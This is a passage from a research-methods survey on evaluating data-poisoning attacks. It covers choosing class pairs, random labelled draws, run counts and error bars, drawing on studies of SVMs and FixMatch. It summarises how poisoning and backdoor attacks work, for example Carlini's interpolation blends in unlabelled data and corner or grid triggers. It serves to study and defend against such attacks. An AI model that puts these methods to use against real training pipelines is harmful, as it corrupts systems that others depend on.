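Increases ranged from 2.4 to 6.6 points across three pairs of digits from the same dataset. The pair 1 and 7, which both Liu and colleagues and Franci and colleagues used, was the most resistant for both classifiers. Suya and colleagues chose the other two pairs to represent easier and harder targets, so the results don't show how common each kind is among the 45 pairs.

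The Dogfish figure should be treated with caution because the paper's text gives an increase of about 9 points, while its main table gives 7.9. The error after poisoning was 8.7%, so the text may give that figure by mistake. The dataset is also small, and the attacker could see the test data. The poisoned model's error was 31.8% on the test examples but 6.5% on the clean training examples. Suya and colleagues recognised that the attack had overfitted to the test data and used both sets of examples for their main results.

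Poisoning that shifts the cut-off between two classes does less damage when the classes are far apart relative to their spread. Suppose the scores of both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, and their averages are four standard deviations apart. The best cut-off is halfway between them and gives an error of 2.3%. If poisoning moves the cut-off by one standard deviation, one class's error rises to 15.9% and the other's falls to 0.1%, so the average error is 8.0%. If the averages are six standard deviations apart, the same shift raises the average error from 0.1% to only 1.1%, because few examples lie near the cut-off.

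For this one-dimensional case, Suya and colleagues work out the best possible attack exactly. The attacker needs poisoned examples only at the two ends of the permitted region, each labelled as the class at the other end. If the region is large enough, these examples can reverse the classifier's direction, raising its error from 2.3% to 97.7%.

For linear classifiers in general, they prove an upper limit on the damage:

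error after the best attack ≤ L + ε × ℓ(size)

Here L is the clean model's average loss on clean data, ε is the poisoned share and ℓ(size) is the clean model's greatest possible loss on a permitted example. The proof has three steps. First, the error rate is never higher than the average loss, because the loss on every misclassified example is at least 1. Second, training chooses the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data, so the poisoned model's total can't exceed the clean model's. Third, the clean model's loss on any poisoned example is at most ℓ(size).

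For an SVM, ℓ(size) is one plus the size of the region. If L is 0.05, ε is 3% and the size is 4, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 × 5 = 20%, and it rises to 35% if the size is 9. Better-separated classes usually have a smaller L, and a smaller region reduces the second term.

The theorem can prove that a task resists poisoning, but not that it is vulnerable. In practice, the limits were too high to prove resistance. For the digits 1 and 7, Suya and colleagues calculated an approximate limit of 20.1%, while the best attack reached an error of 3.6%. For Dogfish, the approximate limit was 34.9% and the best attack reached 8.7%. A stronger attack might therefore succeed on tasks that now look resistant.

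### How far the explanation goes

The ratios fit the pattern in the table, but there are only seven tasks, and two of them are versions of the same dataset. The ratios also rank Dogfish and the digits 4 and 9 differently. Dogfish has the higher ratio of separation to spread but the lower ratio of separation to region size, and Suya and colleagues give no formula for combining them. They calculated the ratios from correctly classified examples only. This hardly matters for most tasks, but the clean SVM misclassifies 21.5% of examples in Adult, and including them reduces its ratio of separation to spread from 9.65 to 1.45.

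To test for a causal link, Suya and colleagues altered the task with 1s and 7s. When they let the poisoned images have pixel values up to 10 instead of 1, poisoning raised the error by 15.6 points instead of 2.4, with the clean data unchanged. Such images couldn't exist, but the experiment isolates the effect of the size of the region the poisoned images can occupy. In another experiment, they replaced examples far from the cut-off with copies of examples near it. Poisoning then raised the error by up to 8.1 points, while the clean error stayed close to 1%. However, both ratios fell, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of separation and spread.

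Resistance also depends on the features. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from networks of different quality. Better features increased both ratios, separation over spread and separation over region size, and reduced the damage. Each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the error increase. With networks trained without images of either class, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for separation over spread and −0.90 for separation over region size. A pair that is vulnerable as raw pixels may therefore be resistant with learned features, so researchers should name the features when they call a pair easy or hard.

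The separation between classes affects defences as well as attacks. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) includes a defence that flags training examples very close to the average of the opposite class. The defence scored perfectly on two well-separated MNIST classes but did worse on two CIFAR-10 classes, because genuine examples of one class can also lie near the average of the other. Testing a defence only on an easy pair can therefore overstate how well it works.

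These results concern an attacker who adds examples, so they don't carry over directly to label flipping in a graph, where the digits 1 and 7 were an easy target for Franci and colleagues' attack.

### Attacks on all the classes

Muñoz-González and colleagues were the first to extend poisoning attacks to more than two classes, and they reported that earlier work had attacked only two-class learners. In their formulation, the attacker chooses poisoned training examples by their effect on a set of clean validation examples. To cause errors in general, the attacker maximises the trained model's loss on the validation set. To cause a particular error, the attacker relabels validation examples with the desired wrong answers, for instance by marking every 8 as a 3, and minimises the loss on those labels. Leaving the other labels correct keeps the model accurate on those classes.

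Either attack has to account for how each poisoned example changes the whole course of training. Earlier attacks did this with equations that were impractical for neural networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues traced the training steps backwards, which avoids storing every intermediate version of the model. They tested this on spam, malware and handwritten digits and reported that a small share of poisoned examples could drastically reduce performance.

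Later attacks did more damage. Suya and colleagues collected published results for all ten classes, again with 3% poisoning. The SVM result comes from Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, who tested their attack against a defence that filtered the data. The other results come from two attacks by Lu, Kamath and Yu, published in 2022 and 2023.

| Model and data | Attack | Clean error (%) | Error increase (points) |
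|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, MNIST | Koh, Steinhardt and Liang | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2022 attack | 7.7 | 22.9 |
| Small neural network, MNIST | 2022 attack | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Small neural network, MNIST | 2023 attack | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| Small neural network, CIFAR-10 | 2022 attack | 31.0 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-18 (a deeper network), CIFAR-10 | 2023 attack | 4.8 | 13.7 |

For logistic regression, error rose by 22.9 points on ten digits, four times the 5.8-point rise on 4s and 9s, the most vulnerable pair that Suya and colleagues tested. Part of the gap arises because a ten-class model starts with a larger advantage over guessing. The attacks removed 28% of that advantage with ten classes and 13% with 4s and 9s. The remaining gap could reflect more vulnerable pairs among the other digits. The lowest ratio of separation to spread for the ten-class model was 1.15, close to the value for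 Enron. The attacks also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the number of classes.

A task can seem resistant only because the attack is weak. On MNIST, an improved attack on the same small network with the same budget increased the error by 9.6 points rather than 1.1.

The ratios also failed to predict which network was more vulnerable. ResNet-18's features separated the CIFAR-10 classes better than the small network's features separated the digits, but the 2023 attack did more damage to ResNet-18. Suya and colleagues conclude that their explanation may hold for similar models but not for models with very different architectures.

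Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* how much the choice of wrong class matters in attacks against individual images. They took 100 test images of planes from CIFAR-10 and tried to make a network classify each as every one of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attacks. In each attack, they slightly altered 1% of the training images without changing their labels, and counted a success only if the network gave the chosen class. They repeated each attack eight times with newly initialised networks.

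The average success rate was 78.94%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in all eight trials, while 17% succeeded in three or fewer. For the same image, the rate also varied considerably with the wrong class chosen as the target. An experiment with only planes and ships would have covered just one of the nine possible wrong classes for each image.

Xu and colleagues argue that averaging over random targets makes attacks look more reliable than they are. They recommend testing attacks on the hardest targets and propose ways to find these without running an attack. For each image, they measured how often a clean network classified it correctly over 40 rounds of training from 100 random starting points. On images that the network consistently classified correctly, the average attack success rate fell as low as 47.28% for some wrong classes, compared with 93.83% for images that it often misclassified.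 For a given wrong class, they calculate the smallest single training step that would make a clean network predict it.

A defender also needs to know which targets are easiest to attack. For two-class tasks, this means testing the most vulnerable pair of classes as well as the most resistant pair, which shows the limits of the attack.

### Choosing and reporting pairs

If a claim is about a ten-class task, the best experiment uses all ten classes, with fewer images of each if computing time is short. Researchers who still need two classes can reduce the risk of an unrepresentative result as follows:

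1. Write down whether the claim is that some pair is vulnerable, that a typical pair is, or that most pairs are. A single pair is enough only for the first.
2. Run all the pairs if possible. At the speeds that Franci and colleagues measured on 1s and 7s, choosing 20 labels for each of the 45 pairs of digits would take about six minutes with the influence attack and 65 with the greedy one. Running label propagation would add to both, but researchers could keep the total down by testing one budget and one share of labelled points.
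3. If that costs too much, rank the pairs using clean data only, for example by clean error or by the ratio of separation to spread. Divide the ranking into easy, medium and hard pairs, and draw the same number at random from each group, as a step up from the 2021 benchmark that draws pairs at random from all classes. Record the random seed and the chosen pairs before running any attack.
4. Add the pair that earlier papers used, but leave it out of the averages unless the random draw also selected it.
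5. For every pair, report the clean error, the error after poisoning and, if the paper gives attack success rates, the clean model's rate for the same output. Then give the median and the range across pairs, and name the pairs at both ends.
6. Run the attack at least once on all the classes, and state the chance error for both versions of the task.

A small sample of pairs can easily miss the vulnerable ones. Suppose five of the 45 pairs are highly vulnerable and researchers draw pairs purely at random. The probability of missing all five is 89% with one pair, 70% with three, 27% with ten and 4% with twenty. Grouping the pairs by difficulty before drawing improves these odds if most of the vulnerable pairs are in one group, as they would be if separation explains vulnerability.

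The 45 results are not independent, because each class appears in nine pairs. If an attack works well on 4s, for example, its results may be higher for all nine pairs that include 4. A table with the classes as rows and columns shows such patterns, and for ten classes it fits on half a page.

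## Drawing the labelled examples at random

After choosing the dataset and its classes, researchers decide which examples to give the learning method with labels. Most draw them at random. When labels are few, the particular examples drawn can change the clean error, the damage an attack does and the ranking of several attacks.

### Clusters that get no label

Most datasets contain clusters of similar examples, such as digits written in the same style. Label propagation links the members of a cluster strongly to one another and weakly to everything else, so a single labelled point can determine the labels of the whole cluster. A cluster without a labelled point takes its labels from neighbouring clusters through the weak links. If those neighbours belong to the other class, the whole cluster is mislabelled before any attack.

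If a cluster holds a share p of a large dataset and researchers label n examples chosen at random, the chance that none of them come from the cluster is (1 − p)^n.

| Labels drawn | Chance of missing a cluster with 10% of the data | Chance of missing a cluster with 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 250 | Practically 0 | 8% |
| 650 | Practically 0 | 0.1% |

The second row is close to Liu and colleagues' 50-label experiment, and the last row is Franci and colleagues' smallest MNIST setting. Franci and colleagues' draws would rarely miss an important cluster, while a 50-label draw would miss most small ones.

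A random draw is more likely to miss at least one cluster when there are many clusters. If the data form ten equal clusters and researchers draw 10 labels at random, the chance that every cluster gets one is about 1 in 2,800. On average, 3.5 clusters get none, so the labels of about a third of the data depend on weak links to other clusters.

The draw also affects how much damage an attacker can do by flipping a few labels. Suppose there are ten equal clusters and 30 labels, and each unlabelled point takes the majority label of its cluster. If every cluster had three labels, the attacker would have to flip two of them to change a cluster's majority, so a single flip would not affect the error. However, in 83% of random draws at least one cluster has exactly one label, and flipping that label would mislabel the whole cluster and raise the error by about ten percentage points.

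### Plain and balanced draws

A plain random draw gives every example the same chance of selection, and the number of labels in each class varies. With 50 labels and two classes of equal size, the number of labels in one class has a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.5. About 97% of draws give each class between 18 and 32 labels, and only 11% give exactly 25 each.

The imbalance can matter a lot in label propagation. If γ is so small that all points look about equally similar, every unlabelled point takes roughly the average of the known labels. A draw of 26 labels from one class and 24 from the other would then put every unlabelled point in the first class, for an error of 50%. Graphs with a better γ are less sensitive. The relative imbalance also shrinks with more labels. The standard deviation of the number of labels in a class is 14% of the expected number with 50 labels and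 4.5% with 500, the smallest number that Franci and colleagues used.

In a balanced draw, researchers take the same number of labels from each class. This removes the variation in class counts but hardly reduces the chance of missing a cluster. Suppose each of two classes consists of five equal clusters. A balanced draw of 10 labels misses a given cluster with probability 0.8^5 = 33%, against 35% for a plain draw. To cover the clusters, researchers would have to group the examples by their features and draw from each group. A victim could do the same, because grouping needs no labels.

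Researchers can balance a draw because they already know the labels, but a victim has to pay someone to label each example. If 1% of messages are phishing, a victim who wants 25 labelled phishing messages must get about 2,500 messages labelled. A balanced draw therefore suits claims about victims who label until they fill a quota for each class. If the victim labels a random sample instead, a plain draw is the better match.

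Zhu and colleagues redrew the labelled set whenever a class was missing, a practice that falls between the two. With ten equal classes and 40 labels, researchers who follow this rule discard about 14% of draws. They should report the rule, since the discarded draws are probably among those with the highest clean error.

The balance of the labelled set can matter more than its size. Apruzzese, Laskov and Tastemirova (2022), in *The Impact of Unlabelled Data in Cyberthreat Detection*, tested semi-supervised methods with equal numbers of benign and malicious labels, then with two and five benign labels for each malicious one. On Ember, a collection of Windows programs, the models reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed threats and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of about 0.8 with balanced labels. With five benign labels for each malicious one, they scored between 0.55 and 0.75,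 despite having three times as many labels. One likely reason is that half of Ember is malicious, so the uneven labelled set did not resemble the data.

### Evidence that results depend on the split

The best-known evidence comes from graph neural networks, which researchers had often compared using one fixed split of each dataset. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) compared four prominent networks and found that different splits led to "dramatically different rankings of models". It also found that simpler networks could beat more sophisticated ones when all were tuned equally well. An experiment that uses one split can therefore rank the wrong model first even if its code is correct.

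Rankings do not always change, though. *Variational Inference for Graph Convolutional Networks in the Absence of Graph Data* (2019) tests methods on graphs that an attacker had altered by adding or removing connections, first with the standard split and then with random splits that were the same for every method. All the methods did slightly worse on the random splits. The paper's new method stayed ahead overall, especially when the attacker had added many false connections. One rival did slightly better when the attacker had removed 1,000 or 2,000 connections, but its results varied considerably more than on the standard split. A plausible reading of the two studies together is that large differences between methods persist on a new split, but small ones may not.

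In late 2024, *Graph as a feature* noted that studies of graph neural networks still commonly differed in the number of training nodes, how researchers selected them and the number of labels per class. These differences make it hard to tell whether a better score comes from a better model or from a different setup.

In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) reimplemented widely used methods in a single codebase and found that some were more sensitive than others to the amount of labelled data. A comparison at one label count may therefore not hold at another.

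Methods have since become much better at using few labels, so each label matters more. FixMatch, introduced in 2020, trains a neural network on the labelled images and on the network's own confident guesses for unlabelled ones. On CIFAR-10, it reaches about 95% accuracy with 250 labels and about 90% with 40 (four per class). Four images cannot reliably represent a varied class. For example, if a quarter of the aeroplane photographs show planes on the ground, a random draw of four contains none of these 32% of the time. The network may still learn to recognise them from their similarity to other planes, but if its first confident guesses are wrong, it trains on those errors.

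Apruzzese and colleagues ran a larger test, using random forests to detect network attacks, phishing websites and malware on nine datasets. They compared three ways of using the same labelling budget. The first was to label a random sample and ignore the unlabelled data. The second was to label a random sample and use the model's predictions as the remaining labels. The third was active learning, in which a model trained on examples labelled with half the budget helps choose which examples to label with the other half.

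Using the model's own predictions as labels made no statistically significant difference on any of the nine datasets. The best form of active learning was significantly better than the random sample on seven, no different on one and worse on one. On CTU13, a collection of network traffic, it raised the F1 score from 0.61 to 0.69. In these tests, choosing which examples to label mattered more than using unlabelled data. All the models were random forests, so the result may not hold for methods such as FixMatch that use unlabelled images much more effectively.

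### Draws in attacks on deep semi-supervised learning

Three studies of poisoning attacks on deep semi-supervised learning show how researchers have handled the draw. In all three, the attacker alters only unlabelled images, which victims are less likely to inspect. The table gives each study's design and one result for FixMatch on CIFAR-10.

| Study | Labelled images | What changed between runs | Runs per setting | Attack success |
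|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | 40 | The images used in the attack | 8 | 7 of 8 attempts |
| Connor and Emanuele | 250 | The attacker's target class | 5 | Up to 96.9% |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 100, balanced | Not specified | 5 (median reported) | 88.1% |

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) studies an attacker who wants the model to misclassify one particular image, the target, as a chosen class. The attacker picks a labelled image of that class, the source, and adds to the unlabelled data a series of blends that gradually change from the source to the target. The network first learns the source's label, then assigns it to the nearest blend, then to the next, until the label reaches the target. This resembles label propagation along a path that the attacker built.

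Carlini made eight attempts per setting, each with a new random source and target. Across three datasets and three learning methods, 67% of the attempts succeeded when the poison made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and 91% succeeded when it made up 0.5%. He reused the same images within each table to make its entries easier to compare.

He also trained 1,600 models to test every pairing of 40 source and 40 target images, with half the unlabelled data and a quarter of the usual training time. The attack succeeded 51% of the time. Some sources could poison almost any target while others rarely worked, and Carlini could not explain the difference. Because the source has to be one of the labelled images, a draw that happens to include a strong source gives the attacker an advantage.

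Carlini describes using new source and target images for each attempt but does not mention a new labelled set. If the labelled set stayed the same, the eight attempts show how the attack varies across images for one victim but give little evidence about other victims. Redrawing it would have taken no extra computing time, because every attempt already trained a new model. Carlini could have prepared one labelled set for each of the eight attempts and reused these sets across the table, as he did with the images.

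With only eight attempts per setting, the results can also vary a lot by chance. For MixMatch, another learning method, with 40 labels and 0.1% poison on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Carlini reports 4 successes out of 8 in one table and 6 in another. Differences of this size between neighbouring entries shouldn't count as evidence of a trend. The evidence on adding labels is more convincing when the tests are combined. Across CIFAR-10 and SVHN and all three learning methods, the attack succeeded in 35 of 48 attempts with 40 labels, 30 with 250 and 26 with 4,000. But nearly all of the decline comes from MixMatch and UDA, a third method, on CIFAR-10.

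*Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) studies backdoors in FixMatch models trained with 250 labels. The attacker adds a trigger pattern to the four corners of some unlabelled images and also alters the images to influence which labels the network assigns them. In the first experiment, the attacker poisoned 500 images, 1% of the training set. Connor and Emanuele trained the models for 100,000 steps instead of about a million because they assumed the attacker wants to plant the backdoor as early in training as possible. The models still reached about 90% accuracy.

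The five trials for each attack strength each used a different target class, taken from the first five of CIFAR-10's ten. The spread of the five results therefore includes differences between classes, and it cannot show how much the success rate would vary for one class if the victim labelled different images. Researchers could separate these two sources of variation by running several random draws of labelled examples for each target class. If computing time allowed only ten runs, two draws for each of five classes would give a first estimate of both.

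Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2023), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, used a faint grid covering the whole image as the trigger and added it only to images of the target class. Their labelled sets had the same number of images from each class, even on SVHN, whose classes differ in size. They reported the median of five runs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and of three on STL-10, whose images are larger. They ran each CIFAR-100 setting once because a single FixMatch run took six days. They do not say whether the labelled images changed between runs.

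The median of five results does not reflect how bad the two lowest are. If the success rates were 90%, 88%, 87%, 30% and 10%, the average would be 61% but the median would be 87%, which would not show that the attack fails against two of the five victims.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also varied the number of labels from 50 to 500. As they added labels, the success rate fell and then rose on CIFAR-10, but rose and then fell on SVHN. They left the explanation to future work. The pattern may be partly chance, since each label count uses a different labelled set. Repeating the experiment with several random draws at each count would test this. Building each larger set by adding labels to the smaller one would also make neighbouring results easier to compare.

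A neural network's results can vary even when the labelled examples stay the same, because training starts from random weights. In Xu and colleagues' 2025 experiments on ordinary supervised learning, about a quarter of the attacks succeeded in four to seven of eight trials that differed in the starting weights. To measure how much the draw matters, researchers should therefore train several networks on each draw and compare the variation within draws with the variation between them.

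### What the attacker knows about the draw

In Franci and colleagues' experiments, the attacker sees the labelled set and ranks its members by influence to choose which labels to flip, so the attack adapts to each random draw. This is realistic if the attacker can edit the finished dataset, but less so if the attacker is a dishonest annotator who has to decide before the draw which images to mislabel. With 650 of 13,007 images labelled, an annotator who prepared wrong labels for 100 images in advance would expect only five of them to be used.

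An attack on unlabelled data makes an extra assumption if the attacker knows which examples were drawn for labelling, and that knowledge can make a large difference. Carlini's basic attacker knows at least one labelled image. He also tested an attacker who knows none and has to start from an image that the victim probably hasn't labelled. With 0.5% poison on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the first attacker succeeded in 43 of 48 attempts and the second in 17. Doubling the poison raised the second attacker's successes only to 24. Even without knowing the draw, the second attacker made the model misclassify the target in every attempt, but often as a class other than the intended one.

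Shejwalkar and colleagues found an even larger difference for DeHiB, an earlier backdoor attack. Its attacker trains a model on the victim's labelled data and uses that model to alter the poisoned images so that the victim's network will guess the target class. DeHiB succeeded 35.8% of the time against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had the victim's labelled set, but only 0.9% of the time when the attacker used a random sample of the same size from the same dataset. Against the other four learning methods, the success rate fell from between 11% and 22% to around 1%. The attack depended on the particular images the victim had labelled, so a test that gives the attacker those images is weak evidence of how well the attack would work without them.

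How to run the experiment depends on whether the attacker is assumed to know which examples are labelled. If the attacker knows, researchers should rerun the attack for every new labelled set. If the attacker doesn't, researchers should prepare the poison once, before drawing any labels, and test it against many labelled sets. Preparing new poison for each draw would accidentally give the attacker information about the draw.

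### Using the same draws for every attack

Some draws produce a high error whatever the attacker does. If researchers test two attacks on different draws, the differences between draws affect the comparison. Suppose the error after poisoning has a standard deviation of 4 points between draws, and researchers average five draws for each attack. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of 4 × √(2/5) ≈ 2.5 points, even if the attacks are equally strong. Researchers could not reliably detect a true advantage of one point.

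Testing both attacks on the same five draws removes the variation that affects them equally. If a difficult draw adds 6 points to the error under either attack, it adds nothing to the difference between them. Some variation remains because a draw can favour one attack over the other. For example, a draw that leaves a large cluster with only one labelled example helps an attack that looks for such examples more than one that flips labels at random. Researchers should use the same draws for the clean model too.

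Apruzzese and colleagues built this into their evaluation protocol to address a weakness they found in earlier research. They reviewed 48 papers on semi-supervised learning for threat detection against seven requirements, which include comparing each method with a model trained only on the labelled data, testing several draws, and reporting the size and class balance of each set. No paper met all seven, and only one mentioned a statistical comparison of methods. The review covers detection methods, not attacks, but attack experiments that use a labelled split need the same precautions.

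Their protocol has two levels:

1. Set aside a random test set.
2. From the remaining data, draw a labelled set and treat everything else as unlabelled.
3. Run every method on this draw and test it on the test set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 n times with new labelled sets.
5. Repeat the whole procedure k times with new test sets.

Repeating an experiment with different labelled draws on one test set shows how much results vary with the draw, and repeating it across test sets shows how much they vary with the test data. Franci and colleagues redrew only the labelled set and kept each dataset's standard division into training and test data. Apruzzese and colleagues used 20 labelled draws for each of 5 test sets on six of their datasets, and between 33 and 92 combinations of draw and test set on the other three. This many runs was practical because training a random forest on only the labelled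 examples took less than half a second, whereas Carlini needed 20 hours on a graphics processor for one FixMatch run on CIFAR-10.

### Average, spread and worst draw

Researchers who run several draws must still decide which summary to report. The table shows invented error increases, in percentage points, for two attacks on the same five draws.

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 | Average | Median | Worst |
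|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Attack B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 38 | 10 | 3 | 38 |

The average measures the damage to expect across many victims who choose their labelled examples at random. By this measure, the two attacks are about equally strong. A company that trains hundreds of models on different labelled sets would care most about it.

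The spread measures how far a single victim's result may be from the average. A victim who trains one model under attack A can expect to lose between 10 and 12 points. Under attack B, the average matches none of the five victims' results, since four lose very little and the fifth loses 38 points. When a paper reports only averages, as Franci and colleagues' does, either pattern could have produced them. With only a few draws, the simplest solution is to publish every result.

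The result on the worst draw shows how badly things could go, which matters to a bank or hospital that will train one model and can't tolerate a large failure. It also matters if the attacker can influence which examples the victim labels, for instance by controlling the order in which they reach the annotators. Such an attacker would aim for the worst draw, so an average over random draws would understate the threat.

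The more random draws an experiment makes, the worse its worst result is likely to be. On average, the worst of five draws falls at about the 83rd percentile of all possible draws, ranked by damage, and the worst of 100 at about the 99th. A worst-of-5 result in one paper therefore can't be compared directly with a worst-of-100 result in another. A percentile, such as the damage that 10% of draws exceed, is easier to compare, but estimating it takes many more than five draws.

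Researchers also need to say whether the "worst" draw is the one with the highest error after poisoning or the one with the largest increase in error. The draw with the highest error may have had a high error even without poisoning, and the attack may have done little damage. The draw with the largest increase shows where the attack did the most harm, but the resulting model might still be better than one trained on an unlucky draw without any attack.

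## Deciding how many runs to do and which test to use

The number of runs an experiment needs depends on how much its results vary and how small a difference the researchers want to detect. If every run uses the same labelled draw or the same pair of classes, a statistical test can't show how much the results depend on that choice, so the first step is to list what could vary between runs.

### What varies between runs

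A poisoning experiment has up to five main sources of random variation:

- the labelled draw;
- the pair of classes, if researchers reduce the task to two;
- the target example, if the attacker wants one particular input misclassified;
- the model initialisation, meaning the random weights from which a neural network starts training;
- the data order, in which the network sees the training examples.

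Few experiments have all five sources of randomness. In the main example, label propagation has no random steps, so on a given dataset the transductive error under the influence attack varies only with which points are drawn as the labelled set. The random forest and the neural network add their own randomness.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much different sources of variation affected results on five tasks. It varied each source 200 times while holding the others fixed. The choice of training and test data caused the most variation. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance. Data order and retuning the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) from scratch each caused about as much as initial weights. Many deep-learning papers vary only the initial weights, so their error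 bars leave out the largest source.

Newer work suggests that which sources of variation are largest depends on the task. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), retraining a language model with a new random seed caused about twice as much variation as the choice of the 1,000 test questions. In *Beyond Differences* (2026), which compares methods for estimating treatment effects, the choice of test examples accounted for a median of 88% of the variance on one measure and 70% on another. Researchers should therefore run a small pilot to measure each source in their own setup.

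### Crossing and nesting the sources

Researchers cross two sources of variation when they combine every value of one with every value of the other. They should cross the attacks with everything else, because each attack can run on every class pair, draw and initialisation. Labelled draws have to be nested within class pairs, because a draw of cats and ships can't be used for the digits 1 and 7. Target images have to be nested within classes, because each image belongs to one class.

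Suppose researchers test P class pairs, with D labelled draws for each pair and M initialisations for each draw. If the pairs are a random sample, the variance of the overall average is approximately

σ²_pair / P + σ²_draw / (P × D) + σ²_init / (P × D × M)

where each σ is the standard deviation that one source causes. The table shows what 20 runs achieve if the three standard deviations are 6, 4 and 2 percentage points.

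| Pairs | Draws per pair | Initialisations per draw | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 2.1 |

Every row takes about the same time if preparing a new pair or draw is quick. If the claim concerns only one pair, the first term disappears, and the standard error is 4.0 points with one draw and 1.0 with 20. Using 20 pairs with one draw each would give an even smaller standard error, but it would make it impossible to separate the variation between pairs from the variation between draws.

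Bouthillier and colleagues express the same problem as a correlation. If k runs share some fixed choice, their results have an average correlation ρ, and the variance of their average is

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV

where V is the variance of a single run. As k grows, the first term vanishes but the second approaches ρV, so no number of such runs is worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. When they changed only the initial weights, 100 runs were worth about two independent runs on the most favourable task. Changing everything except the hyperparameters raised this to between 2 and 100, depending on the task.

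*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) analyses 125 BERT models from 25 pretraining seeds, with five fine-tuning seeds each. The pretraining seed accounted for 38% of the variance on two language tasks and 13% on a third. Fine-tuning a single pretrained model 125 times would have missed that share. The paper concludes that a run should include every random stage that the compared methods repeat. If each victim in a poisoning study would label a different set of examples, each run needs a newly drawn labelled set.

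### Error bars for success rates

For an attack success rate p measured over n independent trials, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues compared attacks over 100 trials each. For each trial, they picked one of ten trained networks at random, then a target image, a class to poison and the images to alter. One backdoor attack succeeded in 69% of trials, with a standard error of 4.6 points. With 10 trials, the standard error would have been 14.6 points, and a 95% interval (about two standard errors either side) would have run from 40% to 98%.

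The formula assumes independent trials, but about ten trials used each network. If results from the same network had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error for a claim about new networks would be about 6.4 points.

The usual standard error for a success rate is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If all 8 attempts succeed, the standard error is zero, although an attack that works only 69% of the time would succeed in all 8 about 5% of the time. The 95% Wilson interval for the same result is 68% to 100%. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for some of its success rates.

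To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 60% and 70%, researchers need about 350 trials for each attack.

### Error bars for averages

The 95% confidence interval for the average of n runs with standard deviation s extends t × s/√n on either side of the average. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and is large for small n, because a few runs give a poor estimate of s. It is 4.30 for 3 runs, 2.78 for 5 and 2.26 for 10.

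The third column of the table uses a formula from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) for two methods run on separate draws. The gap between their averages has to exceed t × s × √(2/n), where t now reflects both sets of runs. The last column gives 0.9^n, the chance of seeing no outlier in n draws if one draw in ten produces one.

| Runs per attack | 95% half-width of one average | Smallest significant gap between two attacks | Chance of missing a 1-in-10 outlier |
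|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5s | 2.3s | 73% |
| 5 | 1.2s | 1.5s | 59% |
| 10 | 0.7s | 0.9s | 35% |
| 29 | 0.4s | 0.5s | 5% |

Going from 3 runs to 5 halves the width of the confidence interval, whereas a similar reduction from 10 runs takes 19 more, for a total of 29. The first few extra runs therefore help most when estimating an average. But with ten runs, researchers would still miss a failure that occurs in one run in ten about a third of the time.

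The bootstrap, which resamples the existing runs, doesn't make up for having too few. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 90.0% of the time with 50 seeds and 93.3% with 200. With three runs, the usual bootstrap interval can't extend beyond the lowest and highest results. All three results fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so if results are distributed symmetrically, the interval contains the true average at most 75% of the time.

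### The error bars missing from the main example

Franci and colleagues averaged five runs for the error rates after poisoning and "manually checked the absence of significant variations" instead of publishing the spread. A check by eye can catch an outlier only if it occurs in one of the five runs. If one run in ten is an outlier, five runs will include none 59% of the time.

Even without the spreads, readers can work out how small the spread must be for each gap to be significant. If all the attacks ran on the same five draws, a gap is significant when it exceeds 1.24 times the standard deviation of the differences between attacks. With 5% of the MNIST images labelled and 20% of those labels flipped, the transductive error was 43.98% under the influence attack and 19.46% under the probabilistic one. That gap would be significant unless the differences had a standard deviation of more than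 19 points, which is unlikely. On RCV1, with 5% of the texts labelled and 15% of those labels flipped, the errors were 35.17% and 35.02%. That gap counts as a win in the published table just as the MNIST gap does, but it would be significant only if the standard deviation were below 0.12 points.

Franci and colleagues did publish standard deviations for running time. For the error rates, the spread would have fitted in the same table.

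### The pooled signed-rank test

Franci and colleagues support their comparison with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test subtracts one attack's error from the other's in each setting and ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs. It then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If the attacks were equally strong, the two sums would usually be similar. The p-value is the probability of sums at least as unequal as the observed ones if there were no real difference.

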